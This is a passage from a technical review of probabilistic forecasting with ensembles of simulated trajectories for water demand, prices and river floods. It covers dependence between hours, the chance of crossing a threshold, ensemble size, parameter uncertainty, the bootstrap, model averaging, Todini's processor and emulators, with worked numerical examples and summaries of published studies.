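When a forecast covers several quantities, their values within each member must also be consistent with one another. The utility in the study buys electricity a day ahead and later pays or receives an "imbalance price" for any difference between what it bought and what it used. Kley-Holsteg feeds each simulated path of day-ahead prices into the model for imbalance prices, which keeps the two prices related within every member. Each pair of price paths is then matched with the demand path of the same number. Because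 the demand paths are simulated separately, demand is independent of prices in the resulting members. The justification is that the models' past errors for demand and prices showed little correlation.

A single auction sets day-ahead prices for all 24 hours at once, so these prices have no natural hour-by-hour order. Kley-Holsteg fits a separate model to each hour's prices and then connects the hours by a different method.

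### The 24-hour total under different kinds of dependence

In the toy process, a shock in the first hour adds 1 to demand in that hour, 0.8 in the next, 0.64 in the one after, and so on, for about 4.98 over the whole day. A shock in the last hour adds only 1. In general, a shock with m hours left to act, counting its own, adds 5(1 − 0.8ᵐ) to the total. The shocks are independent, so the variance of the total S is the sum of the squares of these contributions:

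Var(S) = Σ [5(1 − 0.8ᵐ)]² = 445.4, for m = 1, …, 24.

The standard deviation is therefore 21.1. The 24 hourly variances add up to only 61.7, and the 276 covariances contribute the other 383.7, or 86 per cent of the total variance.

A forecaster could combine the same hourly distributions with other kinds of dependence between hours. If the hours were independent, the total would have a standard deviation of 7.9. If they were perfectly aligned, a day that started at the 80th percentile would stay there every hour, and the standard deviation of the total would be the sum of the hourly standard deviations, 38.3. If high and low hours alternated perfectly, the deviations would almost cancel, leaving a standard deviation of 0.4.

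| Dependence between hours | Standard deviation of the 24-hour total | Chance that the total exceeds its mean by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| As in the toy process | 21.1 | 0.078 |
| Independent | 7.9 | 0.00007 |
| Perfectly aligned | 38.3 | 0.217 |
| Perfectly alternating | 0.4 | practically 0 |

The distribution for each hour is the same in all four rows, so checking the forecasts one hour at a time could not reveal which row was right.

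Errors of this size can change the operator's decision. In the earlier repair example, postponing costs 3 units and running the tank dry costs 20, so the operator should go ahead if the chance of failure is below 15 per cent. Suppose the tank holds 30 units more than the expected total. The true chance of failure is 7.8 per cent, but aligned trajectories give 21.7 per cent and lead to a needless delay. If the tank holds 15 units more, the true chance is 24 per cent and the operator should postpone, but treating the hours as independent gives 3 per cent, so the operator would wrongly go ahead.

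### Crossing a threshold at least once

Some failures occur if a limit is exceeded in even a single hour. A river floods a town if it overtops the dyke at any time, and an outlet main cannot meet demand in any hour when demand exceeds its capacity.

Suppose the chance of crossing the threshold is 5 per cent in each of 24 hours. If the same 5 per cent of trajectories cross in every hour, the chance of at least one crossing in the 24 hours is also 5 per cent. If the crossings are spread over as many trajectories as possible, every trajectory contains at least one, because 24 times 5 per cent is more than 100 per cent, and the chance is 100 per cent. The hourly forecasts are therefore consistent with any chance from 5 to 100 per cent. If the hours are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71 per cent.

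Assuming independence made the risk look much too small for the total, but it usually makes the risk of crossing a threshold in at least one hour look too large. In the toy process, demand has an even chance of being above normal in each of the first two hours. The chance that it is above normal in at least one of them is 64 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for independent hours and 50 per cent for aligned ones. High hours come in runs, so the crossings bunch together in the same trajectories. When the values are jointly normal and positively correlated, assuming independence never understates the chance of at least one crossing. A forecaster therefore needs to know which event matters before judging whether assuming independence is cautious.

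Flood forecasters have studied this problem in most detail. Coccia points out that a flood manager will ask how likely the river is to overtop the dykes at any time in the next 24 hours, but most methods can only give the probability that it will do so exactly at hour 24. According to Reggiani and colleagues, methods for correcting river forecasts still deal almost entirely with single future times.

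The answer to the manager's question depends on the highest level within the horizon. Let H* be the top of the dyke. The river stays below it throughout the first t steps only if every one of the t levels is below it, so

P(at least one crossing by step t) = 1 − P(y₁ ≤ H*, …, y_t ≤ H*).

The probability on the right comes from the joint distribution. With an ensemble, the forecaster estimates it by counting the trajectories that cross H* at least once.

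The same calculation shows when the flood is likely to start. The chance of a first crossing at step t is the chance of a crossing by step t minus the chance of a crossing by step t − 1. If 3 per cent of trajectories have crossed by hour 6 and 11 per cent by hour 12, there is an 8 per cent chance that the first crossing will come between those times. The first-crossing probabilities for all the steps add up to the total chance of a flood within the horizon, which may be well below 1. Some forecasters rescale them to add up to 1, which gives the probable timing if a flood occurs. A manager who overlooks this could mistake the rescaled probabilities for the chance of a flood.

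In the thesis, Coccia tested the method on the Po in northern Italy, using a flood model that the regional civil protection service already operated. Coccia estimated the joint distribution from past forecasts and observations instead of simulating it step by step. The forecasts cover 36 hours in three-hour steps, so there are 12 forecast levels and 12 levels to predict. Coccia transformed all 24 variables to a normal scale and estimated their correlations from four years of data. Conditioning on the 12 current forecasts then gives a joint normal distribution for the 12 future levels, including their correlations.

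One benefit appeared at the Ponte Spessa station, where the flood model's warnings often came late at lead times over about 15 hours. In one flood, the model predicted that the river would cross the alarm level several hours later than it did. The chance of a crossing within 18 hours, calculated from all the lead times together, exceeded 80 per cent throughout the 15 hours before the time the model had predicted. If a model is regularly late, this shows up in the correlations between its forecasts and the levels at neighbouring times, which the joint distribution takes into account.

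Coccia also grouped the forecasts by stated probability and compared each group with the observed frequency of crossings. The two agreed fairly well at three stations, but at Ponte Spessa the high stated probabilities were below the observed frequencies in the validation years. The hourly forecasts provide less evidence than their number suggests, because dozens of forecasts made during one flood succeed or fail together. The record from 2000 to 2009 contains nine significant floods, and the two largest fell in the years used to fit the method.

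Barbetta, Coccia and colleagues (2017), in *The multi temporal/multi-model approach to predictive uncertainty assessment*, extended the method to two flood models and tested it on 34 floods at a site on the Tiber. The extended method outperformed the version that treats each lead time separately, and it cut the mean error in the peak level from the original models' 45 centimetres to 5. This improvement in the predicted level does not show whether flooding occurs 30 per cent of the time when the method gives it a 30 per cent chance within the horizon.

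### A test with four dependence structures

Kley-Holsteg and Ziel carried out the toy comparison on real data. They forecast a German supplier's hourly demand 24 hours ahead from 1,000 starting times, which were spread over two years of validation data and fell at different hours of the day. At each starting time, they refitted the model and simulated 1,000 trajectories recursively.

They then made three altered versions of the forecasts, changing only how the simulated values in one hour connect to those in the next. In the aligned version, the trajectories keep the same order from highest to lowest demand in every hour, so they never cross. In the alternating version, the highest trajectory in one hour is the lowest in the next. The independent version connects the values at random.

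The study compared the versions using the energy score, which measures how well an ensemble of whole paths matches the path that occurred (lower is better), and the pinball score, which evaluates each hour separately. It also calculated the probability that 24-hour demand would exceed the capacity of a hypothetical 290,000 m³ tank. The observed frequency of demand exceeding that capacity was 0.0935.

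| Version | Energy score (m³/h) | Pinball score (m³/h) | Forecast chance of exceeding 290,000 m³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as simulated | 1,780 | 148.83 | 0.0934 |
| Aligned | 1,897 | 148.83 | 0.1524 |
| Alternating | 1,991 | 148.83 | 0.0782 |
| Independent | 1,808 | 148.83 | 0.0000 |

The pinball scores, mean absolute errors and other measures of hourly accuracy are identical, which confirms on real data that hourly scores cannot detect a wrong dependence structure. The energy score does detect it. The alternating version has an even worse energy score than a much simpler autoregressive model, which scores 1,953, although the alternating version's hourly forecasts are better. Only the original simulation came reasonably close to the correlations between hours in real demand.

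Removing the dependence affects the energy score much less than it affects the forecast for the tank. The independent version has the second-best energy score, only 1.6 per cent worse than the original, yet it gives the tank no chance of running dry. A utility that chose between forecasts by a small difference in energy score could easily overlook this error, which matters a great deal for storage.

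The close match between 0.0934 and 0.0935 is weaker evidence than it looks. The observed figure is a frequency over many periods, so it shows only that the forecasts were right on average at one threshold. A forecast of 9.35 per cent every day, whatever the season, would have matched it perfectly. Two years contain only about 730 separate 24-hour periods, so even if demand on different days were independent, a frequency near 9 per cent would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. Agreement to a hundredth of a point must therefore be partly luck. Given that standard error, the alternating version's 7.82 per cent is not clearly wrong, even though its trajectories look nothing like real demand.

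Kley-Holsteg and Ziel do not explain why the alternating version comes so close. A likely reason is that its deviations almost cancel within each day, so every trajectory's total stays near the model's expected total for that day. The 0.0782 figure would then be roughly the share of days on which the expected total exceeded 290,000 m³. Much of the variation in demand is predictable, since a naive forecast based only on the average for each hour of the day has a root mean squared error of 1,057 m³/h, compared with 500 m³/h for their model.

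If this is right, the zero for the independent version is puzzling. Independent deviations cancel less completely than alternating ones, so the independent version should give a figure between 0.0782 and 0.0934. A zero would make sense if the random connections joined hours from forecasts made on different days, because the totals would then no longer reflect the difference between high-demand and low-demand days. The paper does not describe the calculation in enough detail to settle this. Averaged over all days, the error from assuming independence may therefore be smaller than the table implies, but on a single day when the tank has little margin, it can still be as large as in the toy process.

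The study also does not show how much parameter uncertainty degrades the forecasts. Its published code for the autoregressive benchmark estimates the coefficients once and builds every trajectory from them by adding randomly chosen past errors, so the benchmark's ensemble omits estimation uncertainty. The study mentions no parameter draws for its main model either, although it recommends averaging over modelling uncertainty. With four years of hourly data, the omission probably makes little difference to a single hour, but it could matter more for the total.

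### Ensembles that do not carry a joint distribution

A file with 1,000 numbered members may not be a set of trajectories. If someone has sorted the values at each step, perhaps to make percentiles easier to read, member 900 is the 90th percentile in every hour, and its values through the day form an aligned path that the model never produced. In the toy process, totals from a sorted file would have a standard deviation of 38.3 instead of the correct 21.1. The original order can't be recovered from the sorted values, so forecasters should save the trajectories before computing any percentiles.

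The opposite error arises when a forecaster has a separate model for each hour and samples from each independently. Each ensemble member then combines arbitrary values from different hours, so totals behave as if the hours were independent. To repair the ensemble, the forecaster has to reorder the values within each hour to restore realistic dependence between hours.

Plotting a few members usually shows both problems. Sorted members never cross, while independently sampled ones jump up and down far more than real demand does.

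A wrong one-step model is harder to spot. Suppose a forecaster of the toy process uses a carry-over of 0.5 when the true value is 0.8. The one-step errors then have a variance of 1.25 instead of 1, and the forecaster sets the variance of the simulated shocks to 1.25. Over a long record, the one-step forecasts appear calibrated because the intervals for the next hour contain the outcome as often as they should. But the simulated 24-hour total has a standard deviation of only 10.6, half the correct figure, and its simulated chance of exceeding the mean by 30 is 0.2 per cent instead of 7.8 per cent.

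The error is so large because the forecaster applies the model repeatedly. After six hours, the true process retains 26 per cent of an initial excess, while the forecaster's model retains less than 2 per cent. The two models give similar forecasts for the next hour but very different runs of high demand.

The record does show a sign of the problem, because successive one-step errors in this example have a correlation of 0.4, whereas a correct model's errors would have none. Kley-Holsteg and Ziel checked for this and found that their model captured the correlation in expected demand well enough. Large errors still tended to follow large errors, even after they had modelled the changing variance, so their simulated days may contain too few clusters of large shocks.

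Inputs can cause a similar problem. If demand depends on temperature and every trajectory uses the same temperature forecast, no trajectory represents a whole afternoon that is five degrees hotter than forecast. The shocks may be wide enough to cover the resulting error in any one hour, but if the simulation draws them independently for each hour, it will miss that the errors all have the same sign.

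Trajectories that are each realistic may still not be a fair sample. Reggiani and colleagues note that the members of an operational ensemble may not come from the same distribution as the real outcomes. For example, if a model makes a river rise too quickly in every run, its trajectories can be smooth and plausible, but the share of them that cross the dyke will overstate the risk.

### How many members are enough

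An ensemble is a random sample, so a second run with new shocks would give slightly different probabilities. If an event has probability p under the model, the share of M independent trajectories that contain it has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/M).

The estimate of the 7.8 per cent chance in the toy process has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points with 50 members, 0.8 with 1,000 and 0.3 with 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many members.

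Rare events need far more trajectories. About 1,200 are enough to estimate a probability of 7.8 per cent with a standard error of a tenth of its value, but estimating the probability of 0.00007 in the independent case with the same relative accuracy takes about 1.4 million. If an event occurs in none of 1,000 trajectories, the forecaster can conclude only that its probability under the model is probably below 0.3 per cent.

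Small ensembles also make it hard to estimate the dependence between steps. A 15-day weather forecast with six-hour steps has 60 lead times. A covariance matrix estimated from 50 members is therefore singular, so some combinations of the 60 values wrongly appear not to vary. Le Coz and colleagues, whose method needs to invert such matrices, suggest stabilising the estimate by regularisation when there are few members relative to lead times. Counting events trajectory by trajectory avoids the matrix, and its accuracy depends on p and M but not on the number of steps.

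Simulating more trajectories reduces only the sampling error. A million trajectories with a carry-over of 0.5 would give a very precise estimate of 0.2 per cent, but the correct value is 7.8 per cent.

Forecasters sometimes have to discard simulated trajectories to save computing time. Kley-Holsteg's pump scheduler has to find a good plan for all trajectories at once, which was not practical with 1,000, so the study reduces them to five. The method chooses these one at a time and weights them so that the small set resembles the full ensemble as closely as possible overall. It does not give priority to extreme days, which matter most for the safety of supply. In tests of how well the reduced sets preserved the extremes, picking trajectories at random did surprisingly well against more elaborate methods. But five random trajectories are too few to capture the extremes reliably. In the toy process,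 about two in three such sets would contain no total more than 30 above the mean.

Schedules based on five trajectories were still better than those based on a single predicted path. The two cost about the same, but the single-path schedules broke the operating limits earlier and left larger differences between the electricity bought and used. Using ten trajectories brought a further modest improvement. Giving more weight to the costliest outcomes made little difference to the schedules, and Kley-Holsteg suggests that this may be partly because the reduction removed extreme trajectories. A utility can keep the full ensemble to calculate the chance that the tank runs dry, and use the reduced set only to search for a schedule.

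## Adding the uncertainty from estimation and model error

A forecaster can add estimation uncertainty and model error to simulated trajectories by drawing parameters from a Bayesian posterior, refitting the model to resampled data, combining several independently built models, or fitting a statistical processor to past pairs of forecasts and observations. These methods cover different but overlapping errors, so a forecaster who uses several can count the same error twice.

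### Bayesian parameter draws

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior distribution for the parameters and updates it with past data to get a posterior distribution. Most models have no simple formula for the posterior, but Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of sampling algorithms, can produce a long list of parameter sets in which each set appears roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. For each set in the list, the forecaster simulates a whole trajectory with fresh shocks. *Scenario Analysis with Multivariate Bayesian Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes this procedure and notes that it gives draws from the joint distribution of the forecasts.

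Suppose a forecaster of the toy process considers carry-overs of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 equally likely. The variance of the 24-hour total is 225 with the lowest value, 445 with the middle one and 1,167 with the highest. The expected total is the same in each case, so the predictive variance is the average, 613. The chance that the total exceeds its mean by more than 30 is 9.7 per cent, compared with 7.8 per cent when the carry-over is fixed at 0.8. Although the uncertainty about the carry-over is symmetric, it raises the variance because a high carry-over lengthens the runs of high demand more than a low one shortens them.

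If several parameters are uncertain, the forecaster should draw them from their joint distribution, because the data often constrain a combination of them better than each one alone.

The draws leave out model error. If the carry-over differs between night and day but the model uses a single value for both, a long record makes the draws of that value nearly identical, even though all of them are wrong.

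### One draw for the whole trajectory

The forecaster must keep the same parameter values for every step of a trajectory. The true carry-over is unknown but constant, so a trajectory that uses 0.9 in the first hour must use 0.9 all day.

A coin shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose its probability of heads, p, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance of heads on any single toss is 1/2, as for a fair coin. The chance of two heads is

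∫ p² dp = 1/3, for p from 0 to 1,

compared with 1/4 for a fair coin, because a head on the first toss makes a high p more likely. A simulation that draws p once and then tosses twice gives the right answer. One that draws a new p for each toss gives 1/4, as if the coin were known to be fair. For 24 heads in a row, the correct chance is 1 in 25, but redrawing p each time gives 1 in 16.8 million.

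*From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) uses a similar example with two forecasters who both give tails a chance of 1/3 on any toss. One believes the tosses are independent, and the other believes the coin always lands the same way up. Their probabilities for ten tails in a row differ by a factor of almost 20,000, yet no test of their single-toss forecasts can distinguish them. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) found clear differences between machine-learning methods when it tested joint predictions of ten outcomes instead of single predictions.

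In the toy process, suppose the forecaster's estimate of normal demand is off by an unknown constant b, which is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. Demand in hour h is then X(h) + b. The offset adds 0.25 to the variance of each hour. It adds 24b to the total, which raises the total's variance by 24² × 0.25 = 144. If the forecaster redraws b every hour, the 24 offsets mostly cancel and add only 24 × 0.25 = 6 to the total's variance.

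| Treatment of the offset | Variance in hour 24 | Variance of the 24-hour total | Chance that the total exceeds its mean by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No offset | 2.78 | 445 | 0.078 |
| Drawn once per trajectory | 3.03 | 589 | 0.108 |
| Redrawn every hour | 3.03 | 451 | 0.079 |

The last two rows have the same hourly distributions but different distributions of the total, which can change the decision about the repair. The operator should postpone the repair if the chance of failure exceeds 15 per cent. If the tank holds 24 units more than the expected total, the chance is 16.1 per cent with a single draw but appears to be 12.9 per cent with hourly redraws.

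The error is even larger if the offset enters the recursion itself. *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Hewing, Arcari and colleagues, 2019) simulated 20,000 trajectories of a process with a carry-over of 0.95 and an offset added at every step, once with a constant offset and once with a new one each time. The constant offset gave a much wider spread because it accumulates until it has shifted the process by 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times its own size, whereas redrawn offsets partly cancel. In the long run, the constant offset contributes 39 times as much variance to a single step as the redrawn one, so redrawing an offset that is actually constant makes even the forecasts for individual steps too narrow.

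Hewing and colleagues found that many established prediction methods treat successive evaluations of an uncertain model as independent, which implicitly redraws the unknown at each step. *The Past Does Matter* (Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart, 2022) also concludes that earlier work wrongly assumed this independence.

The shocks, by contrast, need a new draw at every step. *ViBR-WM* (2026), a paper on predicting how a scene changes from frame to frame, draws the parameters jointly once per trajectory and draws a new disturbance at each step. *Equation discovery with Bayesian tree-adjoining grammars* (2026) first draws the form of the equation, then its parameters, and then simulates the response. It reports that the spread is too small without a further random draw at each step.

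If a parameter changes during the forecast horizon, the forecaster should simulate how it changes. For example, a leak that grows through the day should be simulated as a growing offset, rather than a constant one or one redrawn every hour.

### Refitting to resampled data

The bootstrap measures estimation uncertainty by refitting the model to artificial records, which avoids the need for a prior. For the toy process, the forecaster can proceed as follows:

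1. Fit the carry-over to the real record and keep the one-step errors.
2. Simulate an artificial record of the same length, using shocks picked at random from those errors.
3. Refit the carry-over to the artificial record.
4. Simulate one 24-hour trajectory with the refitted carry-over and new shocks, starting from the latest real reading.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each trajectory.

Resampling blocks of consecutive hours from the record preserves the dependence within each block, whereas picking individual hours at random would destroy the persistence that the model has to estimate.

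A bootstrap ensemble does not necessarily include estimation uncertainty. Besher and colleagues describe a simpler bootstrap that adds a randomly chosen past error to the point forecast for each step without refitting the model, so it omits this uncertainty. If the forecaster picks the errors separately for each step, the resulting trajectories are also unrealistic.

Step 1 uses fitted residuals, which are smaller than the model's errors on new data, so the prediction intervals can contain the outcome too rarely. To correct this, Wu and Politis (2023), in *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models*, replace the fitted residuals with predictive residuals. *Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric autoregressions via bootstrap* (2023) explains how to obtain each predictive residual by leaving out one observation, refitting the model to the rest, and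 recording the error in predicting the observation left out.

For example, when the model is just a mean estimated from 25 independent observations with variance σ², the fitted residuals have a variance of 0.96σ², because each observation pulls the sample mean towards itself. The predictive residuals have a variance of 1.042σ², close to the correct predictive variance of 1.04σ².

Forecasters who use neural networks often use a deep ensemble, which trains the same network several times on the same data from different random starting weights. The weather model in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, for example, combines four separately trained networks. *Position* argues that a deep ensemble captures only the variation due to the random training procedure and leaves out how much the network would change with different data.

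The paper tested this on an artificial problem by comparing a deep ensemble of 10 networks with a reference set trained on 20 different datasets, with 10 random starts for each. The deep ensemble's spread was too small compared with the reference, and so was the spread of bootstrapped ensembles, even though they vary the data. These results come from flexible neural networks, and estimating this uncertainty with the bootstrap is much easier when a model has only a few well-determined coefficients.

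Refitting cannot reveal an error that the whole model family shares. Suppose the extra demand on a warm day is 0.1 times the square of the number of degrees above 20, and the recorded temperatures are spread evenly between 20 and 30 degrees. The best straight line is never wrong by more than 1.7 units in that range. At 40 degrees it predicts 18.3 units of extra demand, but the true figure is 40. With a long record, every bootstrap refit and every posterior draw gives nearly the same line, so the ensemble's predictions for 40 degrees all fall in a narrow band around 18.3.

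Estimates of noise can also include shared errors. In *Position*'s artificial problem, the networks failed to follow a steep part of the curve and treated the resulting error as noise in the data, so they overestimated the noise there and underestimated the model uncertainty. For a single step, the extra noise partly makes up for the missing model uncertainty. It cannot do so for a total, because simulations draw new noise independently at each step. A constant error of 0.5 shifts a 24-hour total by 12 units, whereas 24 independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 give a total with a standard deviation of only 2.4.

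### Several independently built models

A curve fitted to the same temperatures might have predicted about 40 units of extra demand at 40 degrees. The difference between this prediction and the straight line's would have revealed uncertainty that refitting either model could not.

Bayesian model averaging combines K models in a weighted mixture,

p(y) = w₁ g₁(y) + … + w_K g_K(y),

where g_k is the forecast distribution from model k, and the weights add up to 1. If y is a whole path, the forecaster picks a model at random according to the weights and runs it to the end of the horizon. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, about 700 of 1,000 trajectories come from one model and 300 from the other. Picking a model anew each hour would make trajectories jump between two accounts of the same day. *HopCast* (2025) describes a version with equal numbers of trajectories, in which each of M models carries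 its own P simulated paths through all the steps, giving P × M trajectories.

The weights also need to apply to whole trajectories. If a forecaster estimates them separately for each lead time, one model might get a weight of 0.7 for hour 1 and 0.4 for hour 24. No mixture of whole trajectories from the two models can reproduce both weights.

Adding models helps only if they make different errors. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) points out that common ensemble methods draw their members from one class of model, so their uncertainty estimates omit the chance that the class is wrong. *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics* (2013) notes that the members of weather ensembles also share certain structural deficiencies. Even models from separate teams often rely on the same records and assumptions. A utility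 with three models, none of them trained on data from a heatwave, should not treat their agreement about a 40-degree day as strong evidence.

### A processor fitted to past forecasts

Todini's Model Conditional Processor (MCP) estimates the combined effect of errors in parameters, inputs and model form from past pairs of forecasts and observations. It assumes that forecasts and observations are jointly normal after a transformation. Krzysztofowicz's earlier Hydrologic Uncertainty Processor also transforms the data to a normal scale, but according to Coccia and Todini, it can use only one forecasting model at a time. It also relies on an autoregressive prior that suits a falling river better than a rising one.

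For one model and one lead time, the forecaster takes these steps:

1. Sort the n past observations and give the i-th smallest the probability i/(n + 1). Replace it with the value η that has this probability below it in a standard normal distribution. This value is its normal score.
2. Do the same for the n past forecasts to get their normal scores, η̂.
3. Calculate the correlation ρ between η and η̂, and assume that together they follow a joint normal distribution.
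4. Convert the new forecast to its score η̂. The future observation then has a normal score with mean ρη̂ and variance 1 − ρ².
5. Convert the percentiles of this distribution back to the original units.

With a correlation of 0.9 and a forecast score of 2, the outcome has a mean score of 1.8 and a standard deviation of √0.19 = 0.44. The forecast is higher than about 97.7 per cent of past forecasts, but the outcome has only a 32 per cent chance of ranking as high among past observations. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.95 to 2.65, or from the 83rd to the 99.6th percentile of past observations.

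In step 5, the forecaster should convert percentiles rather than the mean. The transformation is nonlinear, so the mean on the normal scale becomes the median in the original units. If the upper end of an interval lies beyond the largest observation, the forecaster has to assume a curve for the tail. Alvisi and Franchini used such curves below the 1st and above the 99th percentile, and assumed that demand could not exceed twice the highest value observed. The upper limit in the example, at the 99.6th percentile, would therefore depend partly on the assumed tail.

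With two forecasting models, the processor conditions on both forecasts. If their scores have correlations ρ₁ and ρ₂ with the observations and r with each other, the variance becomes

1 − (ρ₁² − 2ρ₁ρ₂r + ρ₂²)/(1 − r²).

Suppose each model has a correlation of 0.9 with the observations. If the two forecasts have a correlation of 0.99 with each other, the standard deviation falls only from 0.436 to 0.431, because the second model adds almost no information. If their errors are unrelated, so that the correlation between the forecasts is 0.81, it falls to 0.32. Alvisi and Franchini cite Coccia's thesis, which similarly found that combining two similar river models brought only marginal gains, while combining a physically based model with a data-driven one helped more.

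For their own test, Alvisi and Franchini forecast hourly demand in Castelfranco Emilia, a northern Italian town whose network serves about 23,000 people. They used two forecasting models, a neural network and one that combined daily, weekly and seasonal patterns with short-term persistence. They fitted both models to data from 1998, fitted the processor to the first half of 2000, and tested it on the second half.

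The processor's 95 per cent bands contained close to 95 per cent of the observations in the test period. Their average width was 20 to 26 litres per second with the neural network alone, 16 to 20 with the pattern model alone, and slightly less with both. The combined forecast was also more accurate than either model's alone, especially at longer lead times.

When Alvisi and Franchini fitted the processor to the 1998 data instead, the bands narrowed to 13–16 litres per second and contained only 75–85 per cent of the observations. The forecasting models had adapted to the 1998 data, so their errors in that year were smaller than in real use. Alvisi and Franchini conclude that the data used to fit the processor must represent the models' accuracy in real-time operation. The same condition applies if a utility replaces or retrains a forecasting model, because the old errors may no longer describe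 the new model.

The test covers one town and half a year. Because it evaluates each lead time separately, it supports the 24 hourly distributions but not a forecast of the daily total. Forecasting the total requires the correlations between lead times, which Coccia's extension of the method also estimates.

Gabriele, Biondi and colleagues (2024), in *From Deterministic to Probabilistic Forecasts of Water Demand*, used the processor to combine two neural networks in ten districts, updating its parameters whenever new observations arrived. The processor's median had a lower mean absolute error than both networks in nine districts on the first day of each forecast week, and in all ten for the rest of the week. On the first day, the median had the lowest maximum error in only six districts. The study does not report how often the bands contained the observations.

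High values are particularly difficult for the processor because floods and demand peaks are rare, so a single correlation mostly describes ordinary conditions. Coccia and Todini warn that this can distort the forecast of high flows and overstate their variance. They split the data at a threshold and fit separate distributions to high and low forecasts. With M models, a separate threshold for each would create 2ᴹ groups, many with too few data, so they base the final split on the model that represents high flows best.

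The processor cannot account for errors that never occurred in its record, such as the failure of the straight line near 40 degrees if no recorded day was that hot.

### Emulators and simulators

An emulator that replaces a slow simulator adds its own uncertainty. *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference* (Roberts, Dietze and Huggins, 2026) distinguishes deterministic simulators, which always return the same output for the same inputs, from stochastic ones, whose output varies randomly. For a deterministic simulator, the emulator's uncertainty comes from the limited number of runs. For a stochastic one, the forecaster must also represent the random variation between runs.

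Many emulators are Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. The function's values at any set of inputs are jointly normal, and a covariance function k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the values at x and x′ are related. If X denotes the inputs already run and Q is the variance of the simulator's noise, the remaining variance of the function at a new input x is

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [k(X, X) + QI]⁻¹ k(X, x),

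where I is the identity matrix. The last term is the reduction due to the runs. A new run at x has variance s²(x) + Q. The function and noise variances add because the noise in a new run is independent of the error in the estimated function.

Suppose the function's value at one input has a prior variance of 1, the noise variance is also 1, and the forecaster has nine runs at that input. Then s² is 0.1 and a new run has variance 1.1. With 99 runs, s² would fall to 0.01, but the noise variance would still be 1.

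After nine runs, the sum of 24 new runs at that input has variance 24 × 1 + 24² × 0.1 = 81.6. The first term is natural variability, and the second is larger because all 24 runs share the same error in the function. Treating the runs as independent would give 24 × 1.1 = 26.4. For steps with different inputs, the shared part is the covariance between the function's values at those inputs, so it is largest when the inputs are similar.

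To keep the function consistent along a trajectory, Hewing and colleagues draw each new step conditional on the steps already simulated. The computation needed for this exact method grows with the cube of the horizon. They also tried drawing one approximate version of the whole function from a limited set of building blocks and using it at every step. With ten building blocks, the results were almost indistinguishable from the exact method in their simple examples, though they expect complex applications to need hundreds or thousands. *Emulating complex dynamical simulators with random Fourier features* (2021) similarly draws one version of the emulated function and iterates it through a time series.

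The noise may also vary with the inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Agent Based Models* (2024), a tutorial on simulators that follow many interacting individuals, recommends running the simulator several times at the same inputs. One Gaussian process can then represent the average response and another the logarithm of the noise variance, so that the variance stays positive. Too few repeats make the noise estimate unreliable. *Gearing Gaussian process modeling and sequential design towards noisy simulators* (2024) calls the noise "intrinsic" uncertainty and the uncertainty about the emulated function "extrinsic".

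*Emulation for probabilistic weather forecasting* (Cornford and Barillec, 2010) proposes building an emulator from runs that cover the plausible inputs, regardless of how probable each input is. The forecaster then samples inputs from their actual distribution and passes them through the emulator. The original runs are not necessarily an ensemble in the sense used here, and counting events in them would give the wrong probabilities.

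Neither s² nor Q includes the difference between the simulator and the real system. To forecast a real river or a real town's demand, the forecaster has to add that error separately or estimate it from past observations.

### Avoiding omissions and double counting

Fitted residuals understate forecast errors more as a model gains parameters. In a linear regression with p coefficients and n independent observations, the squared residuals average σ²(1 − p/n), while the squared errors for new outcomes at the same inputs average σ²(1 + p/n). With 10 coefficients and 50 observations, these averages are 0.8σ² and 1.2σ², so a nominal 95 per cent interval made from the fitted residuals contains only about 89 per cent of new outcomes.

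Out-of-sample errors avoid this problem, but they already include estimation uncertainty and model error. Suppose parameter errors account for half the variance of a processor's out-of-sample forecast errors. If the forecaster adds the spread from parameter draws, the variance will be 50 per cent too large and the interval 22 per cent too wide.

Mixing several models can cause a similar mistake. If two models' forecasts have independent errors, each with variance 1, and each model's distribution has that variance, an equal mixture has an average variance of 1.5, with 1 from within the models and 0.5 from their disagreement. But the average of the two forecasts has an error variance of 0.5, because the errors partly cancel. Each model's variance already includes the errors that cause the disagreement, so the mixture counts them twice.

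Leaving out the parameter draws to avoid double counting can cause a larger error. With the mean estimated from 25 observations, as before, the correct variance for the total of 24 new values is 47.0σ². Drawing predictive residuals independently gives only 25.0σ², because the draws do not share the error in the mean. Adding parameter draws to these residuals double counts some of the uncertainty, but the resulting variance of 48.0σ² is only 2 per cent too large. The forecaster can avoid both errors by combining parameter draws with an estimate of σ² that allows for the number of fitted parameters.

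The forecaster can also save the errors of each past 24-hour forecast as a complete path, and add whole paths to the new forecast instead of separate hourly errors. Each path already includes the combined effect of shocks, parameters and model form, and shows how errors persisted that day, so the forecaster adds no further parameter spread. However, a year of daily forecasts yields only about 365 paths, few of them from the hottest days.

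## Measuring how much spread each source contributes

A forecaster whose ensemble combines natural variability, parameter draws and several models may want to know which of them causes most of the spread, and therefore whether a longer record would help. To find out, the forecaster needs some runs that differ only in their shocks.

### Nested ensembles

In a nested ensemble, every run in a group uses the same model or the same parameter draw, with fresh shocks each time. Let Y be the quantity of interest and M the model or draw that defines the group. The law of total variance, the formula that earlier split the predictive variance over θ, also applies when M stands for whole models:

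Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | M)] + Var(E[Y | M]).

The first term, here the average variance within groups, again represents natural variability. The second term is the variance of the group means.

The group means of a real ensemble are averages over a limited number of runs, so they differ partly by chance. Suppose the variance within groups is 8, each group has 20 runs, and the group means have a variance of 1.4. Even if all the models were identical, the means of 20 runs would vary by 8/20 = 0.4. The estimated variance between models is therefore

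1.4 − 8/20 = 1.0,

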